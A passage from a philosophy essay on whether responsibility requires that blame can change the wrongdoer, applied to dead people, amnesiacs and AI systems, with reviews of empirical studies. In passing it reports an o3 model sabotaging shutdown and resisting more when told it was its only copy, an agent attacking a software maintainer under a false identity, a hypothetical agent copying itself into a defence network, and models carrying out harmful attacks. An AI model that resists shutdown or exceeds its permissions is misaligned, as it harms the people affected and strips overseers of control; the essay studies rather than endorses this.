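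They applied their list of 20 such conditions to OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent, and judged that 17 were present. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a free software project online after he rejected its proposed change to the code. The agent was using an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. On Calderonio's view, a human was still in control, because somebody must have started the agent. But this was little use to the maintainer, who could identify only the agent. A register of agents and their owners, like the one Leibo and colleagues discuss, would have helped him more than a decision about whether the agent was responsible.

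## Agents whom blame can no longer change

Wrongdoers die, reform or stop listening, and companies shut programs down, often before anyone discovers what the person or program did. If responsibility requires that blame change an agent's future behaviour, many of these agents may not be responsible for anything.

The table applies the three readings of that requirement, and the backward-looking view, to seven such agents. Each did what people blame it for. The question is whether it is responsible for that wrong at the time they blame it.

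| | Actual-effect reading | Capacity reading | Practice reading | Backward-looking view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead wrongdoer | No | Yes, if the capacity counts at the time of the act; no, if it counts now | Yes, if blaming the dead improves the living | Yes |
| Dying wrongdoer | Only if remorse counts as a change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardened offender | No | Yes, if he could listen but won't | Yes | Yes |
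| Reformed offender | No | Unclear, as she has nothing left to correct | Yes | Yes, perhaps not for ever |
| Person who can't grasp moral reasons | No | No | No, on Vargas's version | Disputed |
| AI system that keeps no memory | Only until the conversation ends | Depends on what counts as the system | Depends on whose conduct counts | Yes, if it understood the wrong |
| AI system about to be retired | No | Yes, if it needs no chance to do better | Depends on whose conduct counts | Yes, if it understood the wrong |

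On the actual-effect reading, almost no one is responsible, and hardened offenders aren't responsible because blame no longer changes them. Klampfer accepts that, on his theory, we shouldn't blame people whom blame can't improve, and that blaming the dead makes no sense. He grants that most people will find this awkward or absurd, but says he is willing to "bite this bullet". He adds that a person who will offend only once should get a milder punishment, because she has no future behaviour to correct. But a court that gives her a milder sentence has still convicted her, so the comparison supports blaming her less but doesn't show that she isn't responsible.

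Klampfer's formula may not exempt the dead from responsibility, since it also counts improvements in other people's conduct. If condemning a dead slave trader makes the living less racist, then the slave trader is responsible under the formula. Klampfer seems to rely here on his separate account of blame, in which blame aims at a fault that the person blamed could still correct.

### The dead

Campbell used historians' judgements as an objection to Schlick's theory, and the objection is strongest for events whose participants are all dead. Punishment cannot improve any of them, so on Schlick's theory it should be meaningless to ask who was responsible. Yet we can sensibly ask whether a medieval king or his general was responsible for a massacre.

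Campbell's argument against the "in principle" version of the theory is also clearest here. The king's motives could once be influenced, but controlling anyone's conduct now doesn't require knowing whom people could have punished in the Middle Ages.

On Jefferson's account, if Colin dies after falsifying the ledger, it remains true that he was responsible and blameworthy while he lived, but it is a mistake to say that he still is. People can still condemn what he did, and even feel outrage at him. In doing so they commit themselves to the claim that he would be a suitable target of blame if he were alive.

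Suppose Colin cheated two tenants, and one finds out an hour before his death and the other an hour after it. On Jefferson's view, only the first can truly say that Colin is blameworthy, while the second can say only that he was. Yet Colin treated both tenants the same way, and the second isn't mistaken about anything he did. Changing "is" to "was" does little harm, but the only reason to insist on it is to preserve the theory.

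Jefferson had also suggested that blaming the dead might lead living people who care about their reputation to behave better, but she withdraws this suggestion in *Blaming the dead* (2024). One of her cases is Edward Colston, a slave trader and philanthropist whose statue a crowd in Bristol pulled down and pushed into the harbour in June 2020. Colston cared how people would remember him and wanted a yearly sermon in Bristol cathedral on his birthday. But he could hardly have predicted the moral standards of 2020, and the crowd wasn't trying to deter anyone from becoming a slave trader.

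Jefferson now thinks that blaming the dead affirms a norm among the living. The crowd that toppled Edward Colston's statue acted two weeks after the murder of George Floyd, and by condemning Colston people showed that they opposed a racism that still does harm. This view also explains why hardly anyone is angry with Aristotle for defending slavery, since no one today suffers from the slavery he had in mind.

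This explanation doesn't cover Helen, a widow in a David Lodge novel whom Jefferson also discusses. Helen discovers after her husband's death that he was repeatedly unfaithful. She wants to confront him, which she can't do, and isn't taking a public stand against infidelity. In keeping with his theory of moral conversation, McKenna calls blame of the dead derivative, meaning that it is fitting if it would be fitting to respond that way to the person's face. Jefferson agrees that Helen's blame is fitting, though it can't achieve what she wants from it. But if it is fitting to blame Helen's husband now, it is hard to see why we shouldn't call him blameworthy now.

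If blaming the long dead is mainly a signal to the living, it might not matter whether the dead person was at fault. In 2024 Jefferson advised people to make sure that the facts support a judgement of culpable wrongdoing. But Jefferson's *Why We Blame the Dead* (Blog of the APA, 2026) treats the philosopher David Hume, whom students have condemned for racist remarks in an essay, as a symbol whose personal culpability is not really the issue.

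The earlier advice seems better. Suppose historians found that someone else had written the racist passage and slipped it into Hume's essay. Condemning Hume would have affirmed the norm against racism just as well, but most of his critics would feel they owed him an apology.

### Whether capacity is enough

We can avoid Jefferson's change of tense by asking only about the agent's capacity at the time of the act. Colin could have taken a complaint to heart on the afternoon when he altered the ledger, and his death doesn't change that. The same is true of someone who is dying, and of a hardened offender who was able to listen at the time. This version also excuses the driver whose tea was drugged, because he couldn't have responded to any appeal when he drove off.

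As with Smart's test, it is then unclear why influence should matter. Perhaps it matters because anyone who could have responded to blame could also have seen for himself that the money was the tenant's. But then Colin's ability to act on moral reasons is what counts, and his openness to blame is only a sign of it.

We can test whether responsibility depends on blame's future effects by considering someone who understands what she is doing but whom blame can no longer change. Suppose an illness has left Edith unable to form lasting memories but otherwise unchanged. She takes £50 from her neighbour's purse, knowing that this is stealing. Within fifteen minutes she will forget the theft and anything the neighbour says about it. Blame cannot teach her a lasting lesson, but she seems as responsible for taking the money as she would have been before her illness.

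Years of praise and blame, by contrast, will probably turn a newborn baby into a moral agent, but it can't yet act on a moral reason, and nobody thinks it is responsible for keeping the household awake.

Edith is a harder case for Jefferson than the very wise person who can develop no further. Jefferson doubted that such a person could commit an avoidable wrong and still have nothing to learn. Edith may have plenty to learn, but she can't retain what she learns. Jefferson could answer that other people's expectations still help to keep her honest from moment to moment, since maintaining moral agency counts as well as developing it. This may be true, but she is still only slightly open to blame, and she seems no less responsible for that.

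The reformed offender raises a different problem. Suppose Ruth has kept honest books for thirty years when the tenant's daughter finds the old ledger. Ruth could still take a reproach to heart, but she has nothing left to correct. On Arneson's definition, she isn't influenceable with respect to that act, and so isn't responsible for it. Yet her saying that the false entry was her fault is part of what would convince us she had reformed, and it would be very odd if her reform made this untrue.

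The backward-looking view doesn't imply that people should blame Ruth forever. Fazeli, in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, argues that blameworthiness diminishes as wrongdoers receive the moral harm they deserve, and may eventually end, even for someone long dead. If Ruth has spent years feeling guilty, both Fazeli and the influence theorist might no longer blame her. But suppose she forgot the tenant within a week and became honest only because her next job paid well. The influence theorist still has no reason to blame her, but on Fazeli's view she apparently hasn't yet received much of the moral harm she deserves.

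So requiring only the capacity to change, rather than actual change, keeps most of the theory's verdicts but abandons most of the reason for holding it. Blame's influence may still explain why people blame each other at all, since they might never have started if nobody ever responded to it. But that would explain the practice without making Edith's responsibility depend on what she can remember.

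### People who cannot grasp moral reasons

Some people may lack the capacity both when they act and afterwards. The usual example is psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness and a lack of remorse. Philosophers disagree about whether people with this disorder can understand moral demands. Jefferson exempts them if they are "morally colour blind", but expects such exemptions to be very rare and would rather err on the side of holding people responsible.

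The exemption is limited. Jefferson thinks a court could still find such a person legally responsible. We could also call him callous and his acts cruel, which would hold him responsible in the sense Shoemaker calls attributability.

One objection is that a man who cheats a pensioner and laughs about it shows ill will, and deserves blame for that whether or not anyone can improve him. Jefferson answers that there is no point in trying to engage him morally. This is a good reason not to reproach him, but it would also apply to a hardened offender who understands everything and will never listen.

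It would be better to say that the man could not have seen the pensioner's loss as a reason against cheating her. Many defenders of the backward-looking view can agree, because they think blame makes sense only if its target can understand a moral demand. Others think the man's contempt is enough for blame, and that we can protest against it even if he will never see what is wrong with it. Because defenders of the backward-looking view disagree about psychopathy, it does little to show whether influence matters.

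Vargas would presumably also exempt a morally colour-blind person, because they would fail his separate test for responsible agents. He and Jefferson are more likely to disagree about Edith, who can detect moral considerations.

### Which part of an AI system would have to change

An AI system that keeps no memory resembles Edith. It can act on a complaint until the conversation ends, but the next conversation starts with no record of it. Nobody doubts that the Edith who hears the reproach is the same person who took the money. With software, though, we first have to decide what the complaint is supposed to change. If the letting agency keeps its program running and the tenant writes to it, we face that question.

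The tenant's complaint immediately affects the current conversation, because the program's next answers depend on the text so far. But the program may have altered the ledger in an earlier conversation that has ended. In that case, if each conversation is a separate agent, he is complaining to a different agent from the one that cheated him.

The stored model's weights do not change unless its developers retrain it on the complaint. Retraining would also change how copies of it behave in dental surgeries and travel agencies, which had nothing to do with the deposit.

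The deployed agent consists of the model, the letting agency's instructions and any notes the agent keeps. It is the most natural thing to compare with Ruth, because it can have a record of the false entry and apply a lesson from it to the next tenant. But the agency can replace only the model or delete only the notes, and it isn't obvious which of these changes would leave the same agent in place.

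Finally, a later model may treat tenants better because its training included the complaint, but this doesn't change the agent that did the wrong. If improving a successor were enough for responsibility, almost anything with a well-documented failure would count as responsible, including a collapsed bridge that engineers studied to build a better one.

The capacity reading therefore requires that the thing that could change be the same thing that did the wrong, a condition that hardly needs stating for people. The backward-looking view also has to identify the wrongdoer, but it doesn't require that the wrongdoer still exist.

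In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat agents that blame can no longer change as an urgent legal problem. They imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection.

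Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI system's act to a human who may have to answer for it, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that acted. They think the law needs both, because the people who use AI agents often can't predict or watch what the agents do. If a shop assistant murders several people, the law may hold the employer liable, but it would be perverse if the law could never punish the assistant.

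To show why goals matter in counting agents, Arbel and colleagues describe twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will deter them. By this test, seventeen copies of a program might be one agent or seventeen, depending on their goals.

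There is a little evidence about what AI systems count as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 trials. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. It may, but models are sensitive to wording in many ways, so a few changes of phrase can't settle what they count as themselves.

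### Whether sanctions can reach an agent that is about to end

Arbel and colleagues argue that sanctions can work on anything that competently pursues goals. Such an agent already changes its plans when a tool fails or a route becomes expensive. If it is likely to lose more than it gains by cheating, it will tend not to cheat. It does not have to be conscious, fear the penalty or think cheating is wrong.

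Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An agent could act for it only with a secure digital key, and a public register would connect each A-corp to its owners. Agents that held the main key would have a strong reason to share it only with agents whose goals matched their own, since a bad choice could ruin the A-corp. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. They expect each surviving A-corp to behave as a single agent, without anyone having to settle what an AI agent is.

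Nearly every goal requires money and computing power, so a fine hinders even an agent with no particular dislike of fines. This partly answers Schmitz and Bryson, who doubted that penalties could reliably influence a machine because engineers can remove whatever makes it respond.

The argument is weakest for an agent that is about to end. Suppose the letting agency's program works through an A-corp, which would gain £1,000 by keeping the tenant's deposit. There is a 50% chance that a court will find out and take £5,000, so keeping the deposit would lose the A-corp £1,500 on average. A program that aims to build up the A-corp's funds over the years will therefore leave the deposit alone. But if the program's only goal is a healthy balance by five o'clock, when the agency will shut it down, keeping the deposit helps, because any fine would come after the shutdown.

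Arbel and colleagues could reply that agents with such short-sighted goals would ruin their A-corps, and that competition would favour agents whose goals extend past their own shutdown. The prospect of a fine could then restrain a program in its last ten minutes, although the program could learn nothing from the fine itself. Competition could also improve how A-corps behave by removing the bad ones, without improving any agent.

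The A-corp is still only a proposal, but it would work well for compensation. The tenant could recover his deposit from the A-corp years later, even if it had replaced every program that worked for it. But if he also wanted the program that cheated him to admit it, he would reach only replacements that had never read his ledger.

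## What is known about whether blame changes people and AI systems

Whether blame improves conduct is an empirical question, and several of the theories depend on the answer. Klampfer admits that this is still disputed, and Jefferson would drop any way of blaming that turned out not to foster moral agency. Evidence is hard to get because blame usually comes with information about the wrong. A tenant who reproaches Ruth also tells her which entry was false and how it harmed him, and that information alone might have led her to improve.

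A fair test of whether blame changes people would separate the effect of the reproach from the effect of the information that comes with it. Suppose a chain of letting agencies discovers that 300 of its assistants have each made a false entry, and randomly divides them into three groups of 100. It says nothing to the first group. It sends the second a letter explaining which entry was false and who lost money, and the third the same letter with an angry paragraph from the tenant. A year later, auditors check other records the assistants keep, such as the cleaners' wages, and find that 30 assistants in the first group, 20 in the second and 18 in the third have cheated again. Anyone who compared only the first and third groups would conclude that blame stopped 12 people from cheating, although the information alone stopped ten.

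The auditors check wages because an assistant who has learned to be careful only with deposits may not have understood what was wrong. They wait a year because embarrassment wears off.

Such a test bears most directly on the practice reading, since it compares one way of treating wrongdoers with another. On the capacity reading, a good result shows that at least some of the assistants could change in response to blame. A bad result doesn't show that they couldn't, because a hundred people like Colin would produce the same result. No result could settle whether the assistants deserve blame, because even if the angry paragraph made no difference to anybody, the tenants would still have lost their money to people who knew what they were doing.

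### Offenders who meet their victims

The best trials of anything like blame are probably those of restorative justice. Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues (2025) note in *The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people* that definitions of restorative justice stress a process involving the people affected by an offence, such as the victim and the offender. In a restorative justice conference, the two meet face to face, usually with relatives or friends. The victim describes what the crime did, and the offender has to answer.

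In *Are Restorative Justice Conferences Effective in Reducing Repeat Offending?*, Sherman, Strang and colleagues (2015) combined ten randomised trials with a total of 1,880 accused or convicted offenders. All the offenders and their victims had agreed to meet before they were randomly assigned to a conference or not. The researchers counted convictions over two years and included everyone assigned to a conference, even if it never took place. On average, conferences modestly reduced the frequency of repeat offending. The College of Policing reports in *Restorative justice conferencing* that the individual trials found between 7% and 45% fewer repeat convictions or arrests.

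The benefit is uneven. The College of Policing reports a clear effect on violent crime but no significant difference for property crime, the kind Ruth committed. When reviewers combined four trials with 1,447 young offenders, they found no significant effect. In *Protocol*, a plan for a newer review of work with young people, Gaffney, Jolliffe and colleagues (2024) list age, sex, ethnicity and the form of the meeting among the things that might alter the result.

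Convictions over two years are a good measure of conduct in new situations, although they miss unsolved crimes. The comparison group is less satisfactory because its members went through ordinary justice, which also blames people, often severely. A conference also offers much more than blame, because the offender learns what the victim suffered, can apologise and goes home with relatives who heard it all. Conferences worked better when they were added to procedures such as prison than when they replaced them. This helps a little, because when a conference is added, both groups face the same official condemnation, so the meeting itself is more likely to explain the difference. We would learn more about blame if some offenders read a plain statement of what the victim suffered, and others heard the victim say the same things in anger.

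For the capacity reading, the trials suggest that some offenders can change in response to what happens at a conference. If 50 of 100 offenders would be convicted again without a conference and 42 with one, the conferences presumably prevented about eight people from being convicted again. But nobody can identify those eight, or tell whether the other 42 were unable to listen or merely unwilling. The trials also excluded anyone who refused to meet the victim, as Colin probably would.

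### Guilt, shame and treatment without blame

The effect of blame may depend on whether it causes guilt or shame. Psychologists often describe guilt as being about a particular act and shame as being about oneself as a whole. June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, measured how prone 476 jail inmates were to each feeling and then looked at reoffending after release. Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year. Proneness to shame did not predict reoffending overall, apparently because two opposite effects offset each other. Shame-prone inmates tended to blame other people for their troubles, which went with more reoffending, but apart from that tendency, proneness to shame went with less reoffending.

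On this evidence, the tenant should hope that Ruth thinks about what she did to him rather than about what a terrible person she is. But Tangney and colleagues measured the inmates' lasting dispositions, not the effects of anything people said to them. People who are prone to guilt may also be more thoughtful or have more to lose. So the study doesn't show that blame reduces reoffending, even by causing guilt. It does suggest that people who understand equally well that they broke the law may differ in how ready they are to learn from it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a person's capacity from their understanding.

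Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has worked in a therapeutic community for people with personality disorders, thinks clinicians can hold patients responsible without blaming them. In *Responsibility without Blame* (2011), she describes a dilemma staff face when patients harm themselves or others. Treatment depends on patients seeing that they have some choice about what they do, so staff can't simply excuse them. But blame tends to make these patients feel rejected, and they may then leave treatment or do more harm.

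Pickard's solution is to distinguish the judgement that someone is responsible, or even blameworthy, from the hostile feelings people think his wrongdoing entitles them to. If a patient smashes a window, for example, staff can ask him why he did it, expect him to do better and make him pay for the glass without those feelings. It helps if they keep in mind his past, which often includes abuse or neglect.

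If Pickard is right, a person can respond well to being held responsible but badly to being blamed. Someone who thinks that blame in particular must be able to improve responsible agents would have to exempt the patient, even though a calm demand changes him. An influence theorist would do better to count every way of holding someone responsible, and Arneson's definition already includes reward and punishment. But then blame has no special place in the theory, and the tenant should use whichever approach works best with Ruth.

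Pickard relies largely on clinical experience with patients who are unusually sensitive to rejection. Measuring how much the absence of blame contributes would require comparing two treatments that differ only in whether patients are blamed. Even then, the result might not apply to other people.

### Punishment in games and in psychopathy

Laboratory games have an advantage over trials of conferences, because players can see what everyone did whether or not anybody can punish them. In a public goods game, each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, but a player who keeps all 20 while the others put in everything ends up with 44. A player can therefore earn more by letting others contribute, and contributions usually fall over the rounds.

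In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) ran this game with 240 students, mixing the groups so that no two people met twice. In some rounds, players could spend a token to take three from someone else. They contributed much more in those rounds, and contributions fell again once punishment was no longer possible. Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that human players' final contributions in games of this kind average 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

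People also seem to want a system that allows sanctions. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which players chose to move to groups that had one. But in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities and found that players in some cities often punished those who gave the most, which undermined cooperation. So even if punishment does good on average, those who hold the practice reading have to specify whose practice they mean.

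Blame need not involve a penalty such as losing tokens. In *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (2003), David Masclet, Charles Noussair and colleagues let players give one another points that expressed disapproval but cost nobody anything. At first, these points raised contributions about as much as fines did, but fines worked better over time. This is fairly good evidence that disapproval alone can change what people do.

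This is much weaker evidence that disapproval teaches players anything, because they were still in the same game and could still expect disapproval. If punishment had helped Fehr and Gächter's students see why they should contribute, they would probably have kept contributing after it stopped. Their behaviour looks more like that of driver B, who checks his brakes only as long as the fines last.

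The evidence is mixed on whether punishment can influence people with psychopathy, who are the usual example of people it can't influence. *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (Joseph Newman and David Kosson, 1986) describes an experiment in which prisoners had to learn by trial and error which numbers to respond to. When right responses won money and wrong ones lost it, prisoners with psychopathy made more wrong responses than other prisoners. When the only aim was to avoid losing money, they did as well as the others.

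So these prisoners could still learn from punishment, though apparently less well while they were also pursuing a reward. This may be a serious limitation in practice, since most crimes offer a reward. But the incapacity that matters most for blame is an inability to understand moral demands. Someone can learn to avoid losing money without understanding any moral demand, as a dog can learn to avoid a smack, so the experiment leaves open whether people with psychopathy are morally colour-blind, as Jefferson's exemption requires.

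### Rebuking a language model

Blame's effects should be easier to test fairly in software than in people. We can't observe Colin's behaviour this year both with and without last year's reproach, but a researcher can start a language model from the same point hundreds of times and rebuke it in half of the runs, much as we imagine rerunning Colin's afternoon in Vargas's test. We still have to separate changes within a conversation from changes through training.

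Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, came close to comparing a rebuke with a neutral correction inside a conversation. They recruited 200 Americans with supervisory jobs and had them use GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write a public statement for a company whose toy had led to health complaints. Participants then asked the model twice to improve the statement. The researchers randomly assigned them to do this neutrally, with praise, with anger, or by telling the model it should feel ashamed of its work. Raters who didn't know which tone a participant had used scored the improvement from 1 to 5.

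The average score was 2.84 after neutral messages, 3.32 after blame, 3.53 after anger and 3.70 after praise. Scores were significantly higher after praise and anger than after neutral messages, but not after blame. The average after blame was still about half a point above neutral, and only 131 participants remained in the main analysis, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from blame.

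The study also didn't really test moral blame, since the model had only written a mediocre statement and hadn't wronged anyone. Participants wrote their own messages, so the angry ones may have contained more useful criticism, although the differences remained after adjusting for length. The raters scored only what the model wrote in the same conversation, so the results don't show whether any change would last beyond it.

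In a second task, the model advised the company on whether to warn its customers. A warning could ruin the company and eliminate 200 jobs, while keeping quiet would put the public at risk. Compared with the neutral tone, the model gave less weight to the company's interests when the tone was blaming and less weight to the public's when it was angry. These results are weak evidence, because the overall differences among the four tones fell just short of statistical significance and the paper's abstract describes them differently.

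Blaming the model may also have affected the people who did it. When participants later wrote to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten an important product test, those who had blamed the model wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it. This may be because praise made people kinder, not because blame made them harsher. But anyone who judges the practice of blaming machines by its overall effects has to include its effects on the people who blame them.

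Other experiments have varied only how politely people ask a question. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude, neutral and very polite prompts across three models and found small differences in accuracy, most of them not significant. The results in *Mind Your Tone* (2026) are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, did worst with the neutral tone, though not by much. A rude question isn't a rebuke, because the model hasn't done anything yet. Still, these results make it less likely that hostility in itself has a large or dependable effect.

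A change of answer also doesn't show that a model understood the complaint. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) describes tests in which researchers challenged small models' answers to multiple-choice questions without giving a reason. When the models had to reply briefly, the tendencies to abandon right answers and to correct wrong ones went together, so suppressing one suppressed the other. When the models had more room to reason, the two tendencies no longer went together, and in most settings the models corrected wrong answers more than they abandoned right ones.

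This is more relevant to the capacity reading than the experiments on tone are, because an agent that understands what it is being blamed for should be able to reject a false accusation. A good test of rebukes would therefore include some false ones.

Feedback can even make a model worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports on six small models that carry out tasks by sending commands to other programs. Once the record of a session contained a failed command and its error message, the models became more likely to repeat that exact command. When the models were set to always write the most likely text, they produced the failed command on none of the items before it and the error message were in the record, and on 19% afterwards. Most of the effect came from the command being in the record, and much less from the error message. A rebuke that quotes a small model's mistake in full might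 therefore be a bad way to change its behaviour.

A model that judges an act correctly may still carry it out. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulated tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

### Punishment, apology and guilt among AI agents

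Researchers have also had AI agents play the games economists use to study people. Teo ran the public goods game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of downloadable models. The table compares the models' average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens, with those of human players. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
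| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 |

Punishment slightly reduced contributions at every model size. Players who gave more tended to receive more punishment at three of the sizes and less with the largest model, though Teo regards this pattern as unstable. Teo also tried calling the penalty a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", with no consistent effect, so the condemnation in the word "punishment" seems to have made little difference.

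This doesn't show that the agents were unable to respond to blame. The prompts that Teo prints for the contribution decision list what each player gave and what the agent earned, but they don't mention that anyone punished the agent. A person who found money missing from her account with no explanation wouldn't learn much either. So the experiment provides little evidence about the capacity reading, which concerns agents that receive the blame.

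Other models have cooperated more under sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), conventional language models in that experiment kept contributing 69–94%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, contributed 27–63% and explicitly reasoned towards letting others pay. Because the agents chose their own groups, we can't tell from these figures how much the sanctions helped.

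Many people who blame someone want an apology, partly because they take it as a sign of better conduct to come. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma to examine whether an apology from an AI agent is such a sign. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told pairs of agents running on the same model how a round had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. Four commercial models produced 8,640 game records.

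The models differed greatly in whether they cooperated after apologising. When told that they had betrayed a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised and then almost always cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated about 73% of the time when it had apologised and 41% when it hadn't. For Mistral Large 3, an apology sometimes predicted less cooperation. After a round in which both agents had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't. Mistral also apologised when its partner had betrayed it, and both agents then defected in all 30 of those games that had no earlier history.

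In a second experiment, letting an agent take over part of its partner's penalty when it apologised didn't make apologies reliable. After betraying its partner, Claude took over part of the penalty in 14 of 30 games, and only three of those led to mutual cooperation. In the other 16 games it apologised without doing so, and nine of those led to mutual cooperation.

An AI agent's apology is therefore good evidence of how it will behave only if we already know how that model tends to act after apologising. An agent that apologises and then carries on as before shows no sign of the adjustment that the functional view requires. But Ufeoshi and colleagues didn't test blame, because nobody reproached the agents, and the agents had not really chosen the betrayals they apologised for. The agents also decided for themselves whether to apologise, so whatever led Claude to apologise may also have led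 it to cooperate.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tried to give agents something like guilt. In their simulation, four agents had to keep themselves powered for 13 turns. They could take power from a forbidden grid, but they were told that it supplied hospitals and homes and that using it would harm people. In one version, each use of the grid raised an agent's "guilt" score, and when the score was high enough, the program added a description of the feeling to the agent's input. Helpful acts raised a similar score for satisfaction. These scores reduced use of the grid by up to 54%, and some agents apologised or gave power away without being told to.

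This is a little like the equivalent of guilt that Björnsson and Hess attribute to companies, because it restrains an agent without any outside penalty. However, the score rises automatically, so the agent doesn't have to recognise that it did wrong. A plain reminder that it had used the grid twice might have worked as well, and comparing the two would show whether the language of guilt adds anything. If it does, that would be some evidence that agents can respond to self-reproach, but not that they can respond to reproach from others.

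### Training on criticism and giving accounts

Developers can make the effect of a criticism last by training a model on it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of a criticism they keep. These range from training the model on the original request, the full text of the criticism and a corrected answer to reducing the criticism to a single number. The first method would keep the tenant's explanation of how the false entry wronged him, while the second would give his complaint the same effect as any other low score. But a model trained on the full text may learn to follow criticism even when the criticism is wrong.

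Training can change a model, and if the capacity reading required only that, nearly every model would satisfy it, including a spam filter. It is less clear whether the blame in a complaint adds anything to the correction. One could test this by training two copies of a model on the same complaints, one with the reproaches left in and the other with only the facts, and then comparing whether each copy cheats people in new situations.

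Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose that agents can improve in a different way, by explaining their conduct to one another and to people. They imagine a rescue robot that is late with supplies for people wounded in an earthquake. When the human operator asks why, the robot replies that it was delayed by an obstacle missing from its map. It hadn't requested a new map because its rules allowed requests only when the current map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour for all the robots.

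The robot has a good excuse, so the operator has no reason to blame it, yet its account leads to an improvement. This resembles Pickard's clinic more than the tenant's anger. Cranefield and Oren do allow for sanctions, and they expect a rational agent to take more care over tasks it may have to answer for. They also recognise that people can draw the wrong lesson from an account. The operator in their story orders more frequent mapping flights and postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for them, and a few days later several drones stop working.

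The rescue is only a thought experiment, but Cranefield and Oren suggest building a simulation in which the agents' tasks gradually become harder. If agents that had to explain themselves kept up better than agents that received the same new instructions without having to do so, that would be evidence that they can learn from a demand for reasons. Researchers could then also reproach some of the agents when demanding reasons and see whether those agents did better.
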